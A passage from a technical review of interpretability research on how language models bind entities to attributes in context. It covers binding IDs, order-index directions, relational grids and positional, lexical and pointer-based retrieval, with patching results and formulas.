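The weakest step is the appeal to position independence. The experiment changed only the position that the rotary encoding supplies. If earlier layers have already written something like "second person mentioned" into the residual stream at "Alice", that information moves with the activations. So the argument shows that the pairing depends on something in the activations besides the words and their current token positions. This could be a record of the order of mention rather than an arbitrary label, as Dai, Heinzerling and Inui later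 argued in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). The argument also requires replacing the activations of both pairs at once, whereas the factorizability test replaced at most one name and one country.

### Labels as vectors that add to the content

Copying whole activations can't show how a label and its content fit together. The simplest possibility is that the model adds them:

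$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ is a vector for the content and $b$ is a vector for the label. An entity's label vector, $b_E(1)$, can differ from its attribute's, $b_A(1)$, as long as the model treats the two as a match. Its query and key matrices could do this.

Nobody can observe $b_A(1)$ by itself, because it always comes added to some country. But one can estimate the difference between two labels, $\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations at the second country in one text, subtracted those at the first country in another, and averaged the result over 500 samples. Because the countries in both places are random draws from the same list, their average contents are equal and cancel out:

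$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z_{A_1}(c) - Z_{A_0}(c')\big] = \mathbb{E}[f_A] + b_A(1) - \mathbb{E}[f_A] - b_A(0) = \Delta_A(1)$$

However, the average keeps every systematic difference between countries mentioned first and those mentioned second. If the model encodes order of mention separately from the label, $\Delta_A(1)$ contains both.

With this difference, one can swap two labels and leave the content alone, which is called a mean intervention. Here is an example with vectors of two numbers. Let France be (5, 1) and Thailand (2, 4), and let the label vectors be (1, 0) for label 0 and (0, 2) for label 1. The activations are then

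$$Z_{A_0} = (5,1) + (1,0) = (6,1), \qquad Z_{A_1} = (2,4) + (0,2) = (2,6)$$

and the difference between the labels is $\Delta_A(1) = (0,2) - (1,0) = (-1, 2)$. Adding it at the first country and subtracting it at the second gives

$$(6,1) + (-1,2) = (5,3) = \text{France} + b_A(1)$$
$$(2,6) - (-1,2) = (3,4) = \text{Thailand} + b_A(0)$$

Each country keeps its content but now has the other's label. Bob still has label 1, so a question about Bob should lead to France and the answer "Paris".

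Feng and Steinhardt applied this swap to the countries, to the names, and to both at once. In the accuracies below, the correct answer is the one that fits the original text, so a complete reversal gives 0 and guessing gives 0.5.

| Question about | Vectors used | No intervention | Countries swapped | Names swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Label differences | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
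| Second person | Label differences | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First person | Random | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person | Random | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy fell to almost zero, which means the model reliably gave the other person's city. If the intervention had only damaged the activations, accuracy would have moved towards 0.5. Swapping both sides is a better test, because the two changes should cancel out if the model compares the label at the name with the label at the country. Accuracy did return to at least 0.97.

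The random vectors had the same length as the label differences, and they had practically no effect. This control is fairly easy to pass because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to almost any direction the model uses. It would probably have left most other information intact too.

### Which vectors can serve as labels

The label vectors also turned out to form a continuous space. To explore it, Feng and Steinhardt used the smaller LLaMA-13b, to save computation. They subtracted the label difference from the second pair, so that both pairs had label 0 and accuracy fell to chance. Then they added new vectors to the two pairs and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again. The candidates were combinations of two directions,

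$$\eta\,\Delta(1) + \nu\,\Delta(2)$$

which came from texts with three pairs. In these coordinates the three original labels are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\eta$ and $\nu$ can take other values, including negative ones.

Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the new labels for the two pairs were close together, but it was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. So a model can use labels that it may never have produced, as long as they are far enough apart. In a computer program, by contrast, two variable names are either the same or different, so $x_1$ is no easier to confuse with $x_2$ than with $x_9$.

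The experiment covered a two-dimensional slice of one model's activations, so it doesn't show how large the whole space is or how many labels it can hold. A follow-up, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), uses such a binding subspace to read entity-attribute pairs out of a model's activations.

### Other tasks and other models

If the labels are abstract, a label from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts with three people and three countries. They removed the labels by subtracting the differences for that task, then added differences estimated on other tasks.

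| Source of the label differences | Form of the source text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals (the same task) | Each person lives in the capital of a country | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | All the people first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
| Fruits | Each person likes a food | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | Each shape has a colour | 0.71 |
| Biographies | Each person has a biography | 0.47 |
| No vector added | – | 0.30 |
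| Random directions | – | 0.31 |

Guessing gives about 0.33, and the task's own labels give 0.88, which is the figure to compare the others with. The parallel lists do almost as well, even though the person and the country no longer share a clause, so the labels are not just a by-product of sentence structure. The transfer from colours and shapes is more surprising because the question in that task gives a colour and asks for the shape, so the colour acts as the entity but comes after the shape in each sentence. The low result for biographies is less informative, because that attribute spans many tokens and the researchers did not expect the attribute side of the intervention to work.

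Still, each of these texts has a first, second and third pair, so vectors that encode the order of mention would transfer just as well as arbitrary labels.

To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs and rotated the labels. The first person got the second label, the second person the third, and the third person the first, so the model was expected to give the first person the second person's country, and so on. They tested several sizes of model from the LLaMA and Pythia families of language models. The interventions worked better in larger models, and every sufficiently large model in both families showed the effect. They found this encouraging because people often assume that larger models are harder to interpret. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, later reported that in models that read images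 and text, an object in the picture and its description in words share a binding ID.

Two further tests made the task harder. In one, the question listed four cities with a favourite colour for the resident of each, then asked which colour a person from the context liked. The model had to get from the person to the country, from the country to its capital, and from the capital to the colour. LLaMA-65b, the largest model in the family, had an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.79 without intervention, 0.24 to 0.28 with one side swapped, and 0.71 to 0.77 with both swapped. The accuracy with one side swapped is about what one would expect if the swap reversed the model's choice between two colours. So the model can reason with an edited binding as well as use it to look up a word.

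The other test used statements with three terms, such as a person named Carol who comes from Italy and likes art. The researchers gave the model two of the terms and asked for the third, trying all six ways of assigning names, countries and hobbies to these roles. Accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 with one side swapped, and at least 0.99 with both swapped. But each test kept one of the terms constant, for example by making everyone Italian, so the model still had only two terms to match. A harder case would be a text with a Carol and a Samuel from Italy and another Carol and Samuel from Japan, where neither the name nor the country alone is enough to identify the hobby.

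### An exception in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model does not use binding IDs. The model has to classify a film review as positive or negative, and each option is labeled with a letter. The options come before the review, so the model has to store which letter belongs to which option before it has the information to choose between them. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this unusual order, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a smaller model trained to follow instructions.

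The experiment used two lists of options, both with "Negative" first and "Positive" second. The first list labeled them C and A, and the second labeled them A and C. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from one list to the other, starting at the end of each line and working backwards. Copying the activations at the last token of the option word and the whitespace after it was enough to switch almost all of the model's answers to the other list's letters.

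Binding IDs cannot explain this. The copied tokens, the option and its place among the pairs were the same in both lists, so the binding ID should have been the same too. Under the hypothesis, the researchers had replaced $\Gamma_E(\text{Negative}, 0)$ with an identical copy, which could not have changed any answer. Since the answers did change, the activations must have contained the letter, the only thing that differed between the lists. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The model stores "Negative, which is A" at the option itself, and after that the activations at the letter no longer matter. In the text about Alice and Bob, the equivalent would be storing Alice's name at "France", which the factorizability test ruled out.

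In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later got a different result on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the question comes before the options. They tested whether a model first works out the right option's position in the list and then fetches the letter at that position. They paired questions whose right answers had different positions and different letters, and patched a subspace of the activations from the first question into the second. If the subspace encodes position, the model should answer with the letter that the second question has at the first question's correct position. In the best layers, three models did so 91 to 100 percent of the time on simple questions about colours, and two models did so 84 to 88 percent of the time on school science questions.

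Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found the same sequence in two other models. They trained probes to identify the winning option, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Right after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its letter, which became readable only near the point where the model answers.

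These results don't contradict direct binding. A model that has already read the question can pick an option as it goes through the list and look up one letter at the end, so it doesn't need to store every pairing in advance. The three studies also used different models, so the order of question and options may not be the only reason for the difference. The evidence for direct binding comes from one model and one task with two options.

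### What the experiments left open

All the interventions used two or three entity-attribute pairs. Many schemes could distinguish the first of two pairs from the second, including some that would fail with ten. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that retrieval by order of mention becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle of longer lists.

The experiments also don't explain how a model creates the labels. Feng and Steinhardt studied how the context stores a binding after the model has read it, and their method of freezing the other activations deliberately leaves out how those activations came about. The architecture does set some limits. Since "Alice" comes before "France", the model has to choose Alice's label without knowing her country and then give the same label to the country later. In the parallel lists, which name two people, then two countries, and end with "respectively", the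 model has labelled both countries by the time it reaches the only word that states how to pair them. It must be following some default, and the order of mention would be the obvious one. Training data matter as well, since small networks trained from scratch are more likely to pass the label-swapping test if their data were varied, according to Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*

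Nor did Feng and Steinhardt identify the parts of the model that read the labels. They suspected that certain attention heads compare them, because the score between two tokens,

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

multiplies the contents of one residual stream vector with those of another, and with suitable matrices it could be high when two labels are close and low when they are far apart. That would fit the way nearby labels get confused. But they changed only the activations of the context and observed only the final answers, so their experiments could not show which heads do this, or whether the comparison takes one step or several.

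## Is the label just the order of mention?

Feng and Steinhardt numbered their labels in the order the pairs appear, and their experiments leave open whether a label encodes anything more than this order. Whether their test of position independence answers this question depends on what "position" means.

### Three meanings of "position"

A word's token position is its place in the text, counted in tokens. An entity group's order index is whether the text mentions it first, second, third, and so on. A word's distance from the question is also counted in tokens. The table compares these three measures across four versions of the Alice and Bob text, assuming that each word and each full stop is one token.

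| Change to the text | Token position of "Bob" | Order index of Bob's pair | Tokens from "Bob" to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| "It can be seen that" in front | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Ten filler tokens before the question | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| A sentence about Carol and Italy in front | 19 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose the model writes "second pair" into the vectors at both "Bob" and "Thailand". This label encodes only order, but it doesn't depend on token position, since it is the same in the first three rows. It would therefore pass the test of position independence, which changed only token positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by order index "positional", so the same binding can be position independent in one paper's sense and positional in the other's.

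In a plain list of pairs, an order index serves the same function as an arbitrary label that the model assigns in sequence. Dai and colleagues call the two interchangeable in such lists. Li and Webb's method for measuring binding IDs can't distinguish the two either. They average the model's vectors over questions about the first pair, do the same for the second pair, and treat the two averages as the IDs.

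Still, the two ideas make different predictions. If labels encode order, moving in one direction should lead from the first label to the second and then to the third, whereas arbitrary labels could lie anywhere. The predictions can also differ for texts where an entity has several attributes or is mentioned again later.

### A direction that encodes order

Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B lists of seven object-box pairs, in the form "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by an unfinished sentence, "Box Z contains the". They saved the vector at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the vectors lined up by order index along one direction, regardless of the letter.

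To find out whether the model uses this direction, they moved the vector for the first box along it:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $B$ projects the vector $x$ onto the main directions, $v$ is a step of fixed size, $\beta$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. One step should make the model answer with the contents of the second box, two steps with those of the third, and so on. This is what happened in one of their examples, where the question was always about the first box:

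| Steps added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". According to the researchers, each order index occupies a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can stay inside one range or jump over the next. That fits the earlier finding that models confuse labels that are close together.

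The same pattern held on average in six sets of 1,000 texts, five of them about people who sell, bring or push things. Each item's score peaked when the number of steps roughly matched its index, and after three steps the fourth item was the most common answer. The direction also had this effect in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. But the match between steps and answers was loose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count this study among those in which order alone predicts a model's behaviour poorly once there are seven pairs.

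Later boxes also have higher token positions, so the direction might have encoded token position instead of order. Dai and colleagues put filler of varying length in front of the list, which shifts every token in the list without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order index and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also repeated a dummy pair at the start so that boxes with different order indices had the same token position, and the vectors still lined up by order.

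Another control tested whether one step along the direction just meant "look a few tokens later". The researchers inserted a run of "ah, ah, ah" after the first pair, so that looking a few tokens later would lead the model to an "ah" instead of the second item. The model still switched to the second item much as before.

In another comparison, the texts mention an apple and a box near each other without connecting them ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"). The values for the apple and the box along the direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than when the apple was in the box. The direction therefore has little to do with binding as such, and the model seems to number things in the order they appear, whether or not they belong together. The model can use a shared order index to find which attribute to fetch, but the index doesn't show that the text relates the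 two things.

Dai and colleagues also varied how many items each box holds. With seven items in three boxes, the last item is seventh but its box is only third, so separate counts of items and boxes would put the two far apart. But items tended to be closer to their own box along the direction than to other boxes. A distance threshold also identified the right pairs better on this direction than on other directions. The attribute's index therefore seems to depend partly on the entity it goes with, as a binding ID should.

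The number of dimensions the labels occupy is also informative. Keeping nine arbitrary labels distinct could require up to eight dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that the part of the queries and keys that matches items by order usually has only two or three dimensions, however many entities the texts contain. We would expect an order index to produce this kind of compact, ordered arrangement.

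### What the index counts

An order index could count names or facts, and it could count from the start of the list or back from the question. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested these possibilities on the vector at the last token before the answer. The hypothesis is that in the middle-to-late layers this vector is roughly a sum,

$$h(C, q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

where $c_C$ depends on the context $C$, and $a_p$ depends only on the order index $p$ of the fact that the question $q$ is about. Zhou calls $a_p$ a fact address. If this is right, the difference $a_2 - a_1$ should be the same in every text, and an experimenter can estimate it from some texts and add it in others. Suppose a new list says that Petra eats buckwheat and Freya eats amaranth. Adding the difference to the model's vector for a question about Petra should produce the answer "amaranth".

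With two facts, the direction of the change stayed similar when the names were new (an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.93 in three models, where 1 means identical directions). When Zhou reversed the order of the facts and asked the same two questions, the direction nearly reversed too (cosines of −0.82 to −0.93). A code for the person's name would have given the same direction for both orders.

To separate the order of facts from the order of names, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, the model's vector was closer to the average for the fact's rank than to the average for the name's rank in at least 96 percent of cases. The table gives the share of cases in which adding a vector produced the intended answer. All the lists and paragraphs had four facts.

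| Text and choice of vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Lists with a two-subject fact, vector chosen by order of facts | 65.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| Lists with a two-subject fact, vector chosen by order of names | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Short paragraphs, vector from plain lists | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The choice of layer doesn't explain Llama's low figures. When Zhou replaced the vector at that token with the one the model computes for the other question, Llama gave that question's answer 91.9 percent of the time on plain lists. So the vector determines the answer, but in Llama a smaller part of it is common to all texts. The order index accounted for only 66 percent of the variation between questions about the same text in Qwen, 49 percent in Llama and 29 percent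 in Gemma.

Distance from the question doesn't explain the results. Zhou lengthened some facts and inserted filler so that order and distance predicted different answers. The models' answers followed order more often than distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. Order also seems to be counted from the start of the list. When Zhou cut facts off the end, the arrangement of the remaining addresses hardly changed, even though those facts were now closer to the question.

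The addresses are unevenly spaced. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 13 to 44 percent of the distance between the first two, and the edit worked less well for facts whose addresses were close together. There would be no reason for arbitrary labels to bunch up towards the end of a list.

Zhou, like Dai and colleagues, edited vectors in the question. Their results therefore show what the model searches for, but give less evidence about what it stores at "France" or "Thailand" while reading. In 2026, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied what the model stores.

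### A second index for the relation

A single order index works when each entity has one attribute. It isn't enough for a text in which every product has a country where it was made, another where it was designed, and so on. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* proposes that the model then uses two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Together they pick out a cell in a grid, and the attribute belongs to that cell. An invented text about three products might give this grid:

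| | Made in (1) | Designed in (2) | Exported to (3) | Banned in (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (1) | Peru | Kenya | Japan | Cuba |
| Ring (2) | Italy | Nepal | Chad | Spain |
| Drum (3) | Ghana | Chile | Egypt | Laos |

Here "Nepal" has entity index 2 and relation index 2. The researchers generated texts with this structure in five domains, including cities, jobs and family relations, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as short stories. They then ran Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on them and saved the vector at each attribute, mostly from layer 15.

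Their regression method, partial least squares, finds the few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the two indices, then predicts the indices from the coordinates along those directions. With two to five directions, the predictions had an $R^2$ near 1, meaning they accounted for nearly all the variation in the indices. When the researchers plotted the attributes along the top two directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities separated along one axis and relations along the other.

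The regression worked almost as well when the researchers renumbered the indices as 1, 3, 9, 27 or in other increasing sequences, so they conclude that the model encodes order and not exact numbers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if four clusters of points span three dimensions, a linear regression can assign them any four numbers, even scrambled ones such as 1, 3, 2, 4. The regular grid in two dimensions is better evidence of order.

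To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers shifted activations within it:

$$h^* = h + \alpha W^{\top} s$$

$W$ is the matrix that projects an activation $h$ onto the directions the regression found, $s$ is the desired shift within that small space, and $\alpha$ controls its size. To move an activation from index $j$ to the next one, they set $s$ to the average difference between the two,

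$$s_{j \to j+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(W h^{k}_{j+1} - W h^{k}_{j}\right)$$

where $k$ runs over $n$ examples.

Suppose a story mentions that Sean lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin. If a question about Jose repeats the phrase "is now living in", an induction head could match the phrase and copy the next word without a grid. So the researchers left the relation unstated and gave one example instead: Sean goes with Perm, so what does Jose go with? To answer "Berlin", the model has to infer from "Perm" that the question is about where people live, then find the city that has the same relation to Jose.

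They suggest that the model takes the relation index from the example's answer and the entity index from the name in question, combines them at the last token, and looks for the attribute with that pair of indices. The interventions support this. Raising the relation index at the example's answer lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the same entity's next attribute. Raising the entity index at the name favoured the same attribute of the next entity. Changing either index at the last token had the corresponding effect.

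The researchers also moved the activations at the attributes across the whole plane and recorded how highly the model scored each attribute as an answer. Most cells had their own region of the plane, with the score highest near the middle and falling smoothly towards the edges. In some domains, some cells had no region. The researchers attribute this mainly to using only two dimensions, where regions that are separate in more dimensions can overlap.

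As a control, the researchers disturbed the activations at the attributes with increasing strength, either within the subspace that holds the grid or in a random subspace. Accuracy fell sharply when they disturbed the grid subspace and barely changed when they disturbed the random one. Like Feng and Steinhardt's random vectors, though, this control is easy to pass. The shifts from one index to the next are more convincing because they changed the scores in the direction the researchers had predicted.

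### Does the grid record more than surface order?

If the indices only counted words or clauses in order, changing the layout of a text should destroy the grid. The researchers kept the first entity's sentence unchanged and either shuffled or removed some of the attributes of the other two. For example, a story might give Sean's birthplace and then his home, but reverse the order for Jose. Jose's home would still have relation index 2, although it now comes before his birthplace. A regression trained on the changed texts predicted the indices in the original texts, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

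The shuffling leaves the entity index and everything about the first entity unchanged. Suppose both later entities have their first and third relations swapped. If the score averages the two indices equally, a model that recorded only surface order would still get about 0.47. So a score of 0.8 is good evidence against a plain running count, but it doesn't rule out some influence of surface order.

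A related test varied when each entity came up. The story might mention where a window, a glass and a keyboard were made, and then return to the window to say where it was designed. A running count would label this second mention of the window as fourth. The researchers could still decode its entity index as 1, and regressions trained on one arrangement largely carried over to others. This is probably the best reason to think the entity index belongs to the entity and isn't just a count of clauses. Such an order index records when the text introduced something, and the model can reuse it when the same thing comes up later.

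To check that the grid wasn't a product of one repetitive format, the researchers also built 13 discourse patterns in which the selection of the four relations varied between entities. The $R^2$ was about 0.95 for all of them. In the three simplest patterns, no relation occurred with more than one entity, so the relation index alone identified each attribute. A regression trained on a complex pattern transferred poorly to these three unless it predicted only the relation index. These high scores show that the indices can be decoded from many kinds of text, but not that the model uses them in each.

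The relation index is harder to interpret than the entity index. The names and objects vary from text to text, so a probe can't predict the entity index by recognising a word. But each domain has four fixed relations, and the texts introduce them in the same order. In the texts about products, "designed in" always has index 2. A vector that encoded the meaning "designed in" would predict the relation index as well as one that encoded "second relation", and it would survive the shuffling too.

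Other results suggest that meaning does play a part. In one set of texts, Bob does one job and dislikes three others, with the dislike worded differently each time. The vectors for the three disliked jobs were close together in the subspace, and other groupings of similar relations gave similar results. Random projections showed the pattern much less clearly. The researchers take this as evidence that the subspace encodes more than position. The pattern also means that the relation index is not fully abstract, because a pure counter would keep the second and third relations equally far apart whether or not they mean similar things.

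Transfer between domains could help separate order from meaning, because the relations differ while the indices stay the same. A regression trained on one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another, so the researchers rejected the idea that a single subspace serves all domains. Adding a translation vector that shifts activations from one domain to the other restored good predictions, and they concluded that the domains share a common structure.

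That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The paper defines the translation vector as the average difference between two domains *for the same cell*. Adding it therefore moves the average activation for a cell, such as the second entity and third relation, onto its counterpart in the other domain, so the predictions would improve even if the two grids had nothing in common. The researchers acknowledge that the translation vector may contain some index information, and in some cases it predicted the indices better on its own than the unshifted activations did. A single vector that worked for all twelve cells would be much better evidence. Zhou's results are more encouraging on this point, at least for simple lists. A vector estimated only on sentences about eating worked almost as well for five other relations, once Zhou had adjusted its length.

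The work on the grid also doesn't explain how the model assigns the indices. The researchers did not study how a model selects which people to number when a text mentions ten but only three matter, or what happens when something changes roles, as when a story introduces Berlin as Jose's home and then describes Berlin itself.

Nearly all the texts were synthetic, including the stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The one test on real text used Re-DocRED, a collection of documents in which annotators marked the relations between people, places and other things. The researchers trained the regression on some of these documents and tested it on others. The regression recovered the indices best in documents that closely resembled the training examples.

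## Three ways of retrieving the answer: by order, by name and by pointer

To answer a question about Bob, the model must find "Thailand" among the earlier tokens and retrieve information from it. This section is about the signal at the question's last token that drives this retrieval. How the model marks Bob and Thailand as a pair while reading is a separate question, because the model could search for the same stored pair in several ways. If the activations at "Thailand" encode both the pair's position (second) and a copy of Bob's name, the model could search by either.

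Most earlier work suggested that models retrieve the answer by order of mention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that order is enough only in short texts, and that models also use the identity of the queried item and a direct pointer to the answer.

### What the last token could hold

Suppose the fourth clause of a text says that Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. Each kind of retrieval requires the last token to hold something different:

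- In positional retrieval, it holds the order index of Tim's group, "fourth". The model outputs the food in the fourth group.
- In lexical retrieval, it holds the identity of the queried item, "Tim". The model outputs the food in the group that contains Tim.
- In reflexive retrieval, it holds a pointer to the answer's own token, "tea". The model outputs "tea" if it finds that token in the text.

Reflexive retrieval is useful where lexical retrieval fails, even though it seems to require that the model has already identified the token it is looking for. To answer "Who loves tea?" by lexical retrieval, the model would have to search for "tea" and find it in the vector at "Tim". That vector can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

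Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model gets around this in three steps:

1. At "tea" in the fourth clause, attention copies a pointer to "Tim" from the earlier token.
2. When "tea" comes up again in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer from there.
3. The last token gets the pointer from the question's "tea", uses it to find "Tim", and retrieves the name.

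The pointer is information that matches the token where the name "Tim" is. It does not yet contain the name in a form the model can output.

### One patch, three predictions

In ordinary text, all three kinds of retrieval lead to the same answer, so correct answers can't show which one a model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which the three come apart:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question |
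|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They took the last token's vector from the run on the other text and patched it into the run on the original. The model then had to answer from the original text using a search signal from a question about Ann.

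If the signal is an order index, it means "second", because Ann is in the second group of the other text. The second group of the original text is Joe and jam, so the model should answer "jam". If the signal is Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original text. If the signal is a pointer to "pie", the right answer in the other text, the model should answer "pie", since that word also occurs in the original. If the vector contains nothing that matters for retrieval, the answer should stay "tea".

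The result "pie" is ambiguous because the model may have retrieved the answer before the patch, in which case the researchers copied the answer itself and not a pointer. To distinguish these possibilities, they changed the other text so that Ann loves cod. A copied answer should make the model output "cod", but a copied pointer would have nothing to refer to, because the original text never mentions cod.

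In Gemma-2-2b, patching one layer produced the pointer's answer when the original text contained it, but not when the text lacked it. Patching the next layer produced the answer from the other text in both cases, so the model can name things that are absent from the original text.

The missing "cod" at the earlier layer is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers picked the last layer at which the answer did not yet carry over. But the contrast with "pie" at the same layer does support a pointer. The researchers also blocked attention from the last token to the token that the pointer should find, which stopped the model from giving the answer. Blocking attention had no such effect when they patched one layer later.

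### Order fails in the middle of long lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They tested Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b on eight more tasks. In nine of the ten tasks, each group has three items, such as John, rock music and the piano in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question gives two of them and asks for the third.

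With 20 groups in the text, order alone decided the answer when the patched signal indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, order accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour, and the model also used the name, the pointer or both, depending on the answer's position in its clause. When the answer came first, as "John" does, the model relied on the pointer, as expected from the left-to-right rule. When the answer came last, the model relied mainly on the name, and when it came in between, on both.

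Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions, but they became rarer with distance from the group that the order index pointed to. If the index pointed to the tenth group, for example, the model might answer with an item from the ninth or twelfth. So order still influenced the answer in the middle of the list, but too imprecisely to pick out one group.

The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. As the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, retrieval by order became steadily less reliable for groups in the middle of the list. The results hardly changed when they padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-group texts. The pattern also stayed the same when they randomly varied the wording of each clause among 12 versions.

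Models rely mostly on order for pairs at the ends of a list, which may explain why Feng and Steinhardt's experiments conflict with lexical retrieval. Lexical retrieval requires the activations at "France" to contain Alice's name, but replacing them with the activations at "Italy" from a text about other people still made the model place Alice in Rome. The texts had two pairs, so each pair was at an end of the list. The copied activations could therefore have contained another person's name without visibly affecting the answer.

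Probes suggest that the imprecision is already in the activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the order index and found that groups at the ends were easy to identify, whereas those in the middle overlapped, more so in longer lists. Zhou, who also found that order addresses crowd together, offers a simple model of how this leads to errors. The signal is an address plus random noise, and the model retrieves whichever fact has the nearest address. If $d$ is the distance to the closest other address and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, then

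$$P(\text{error}) \ge \bar{\Phi}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar{\Phi}$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. With $d = 4\sigma$ the model must be wrong at least 2 percent of the time, and with $d = \sigma$ at least 31 percent. In Zhou's experiments, this distance accounted for 82 percent of the variation within each model in how often an edit reached the intended fact.

Crowding explains the decline after the first group better than it explains the recovery at the end. Zhou's edits worked best for the first fact and usually only slightly better for the last fact than for the middle ones, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the order signal was sharp again at the last group. The two studies used lists of different lengths, which may account for some of this difference.

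### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three kinds of retrieval in one formula. The patched signal points to group $i_P$ by order, $i_L$ by name and $i_R$ by pointer. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

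and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The order term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get some of the score. Its width depends on the place in the list,

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. In the other two terms, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each raise the score of a single group. Their weights can differ from one place in the list to another.

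In an example with invented numbers, the order weight is 20, the name weight is 3 and the pointer weight is 1. Order contributes a bell curve centered on group 10 with a width of 4, while the name points to group 4 and the pointer to group 16. Group 10 then scores 2.0. Group 4 gets 0.65 from the edge of the curve and 3 from the name, and wins with 3.65. Group 16 scores 1.65. If the curve is instead centered on group 20 with a width of 0.5, it is much taller, and group 20 scores about 16, far more than the 3 that the name adds. The order weight is the same in both cases, so the width alone can determine whether order wins.

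To fit the formula, the researchers made 150 patches for every combination of the three indices in 20-group texts and averaged the model's probabilities, which gave 8,000 distributions. They used 70 percent of these for fitting and measured similarity on distributions they had held out. The measure is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that have no answer in common. These are the results for Gemma-2-2b on the music task:

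| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Full mixture, but order picks one exact group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Order only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
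| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

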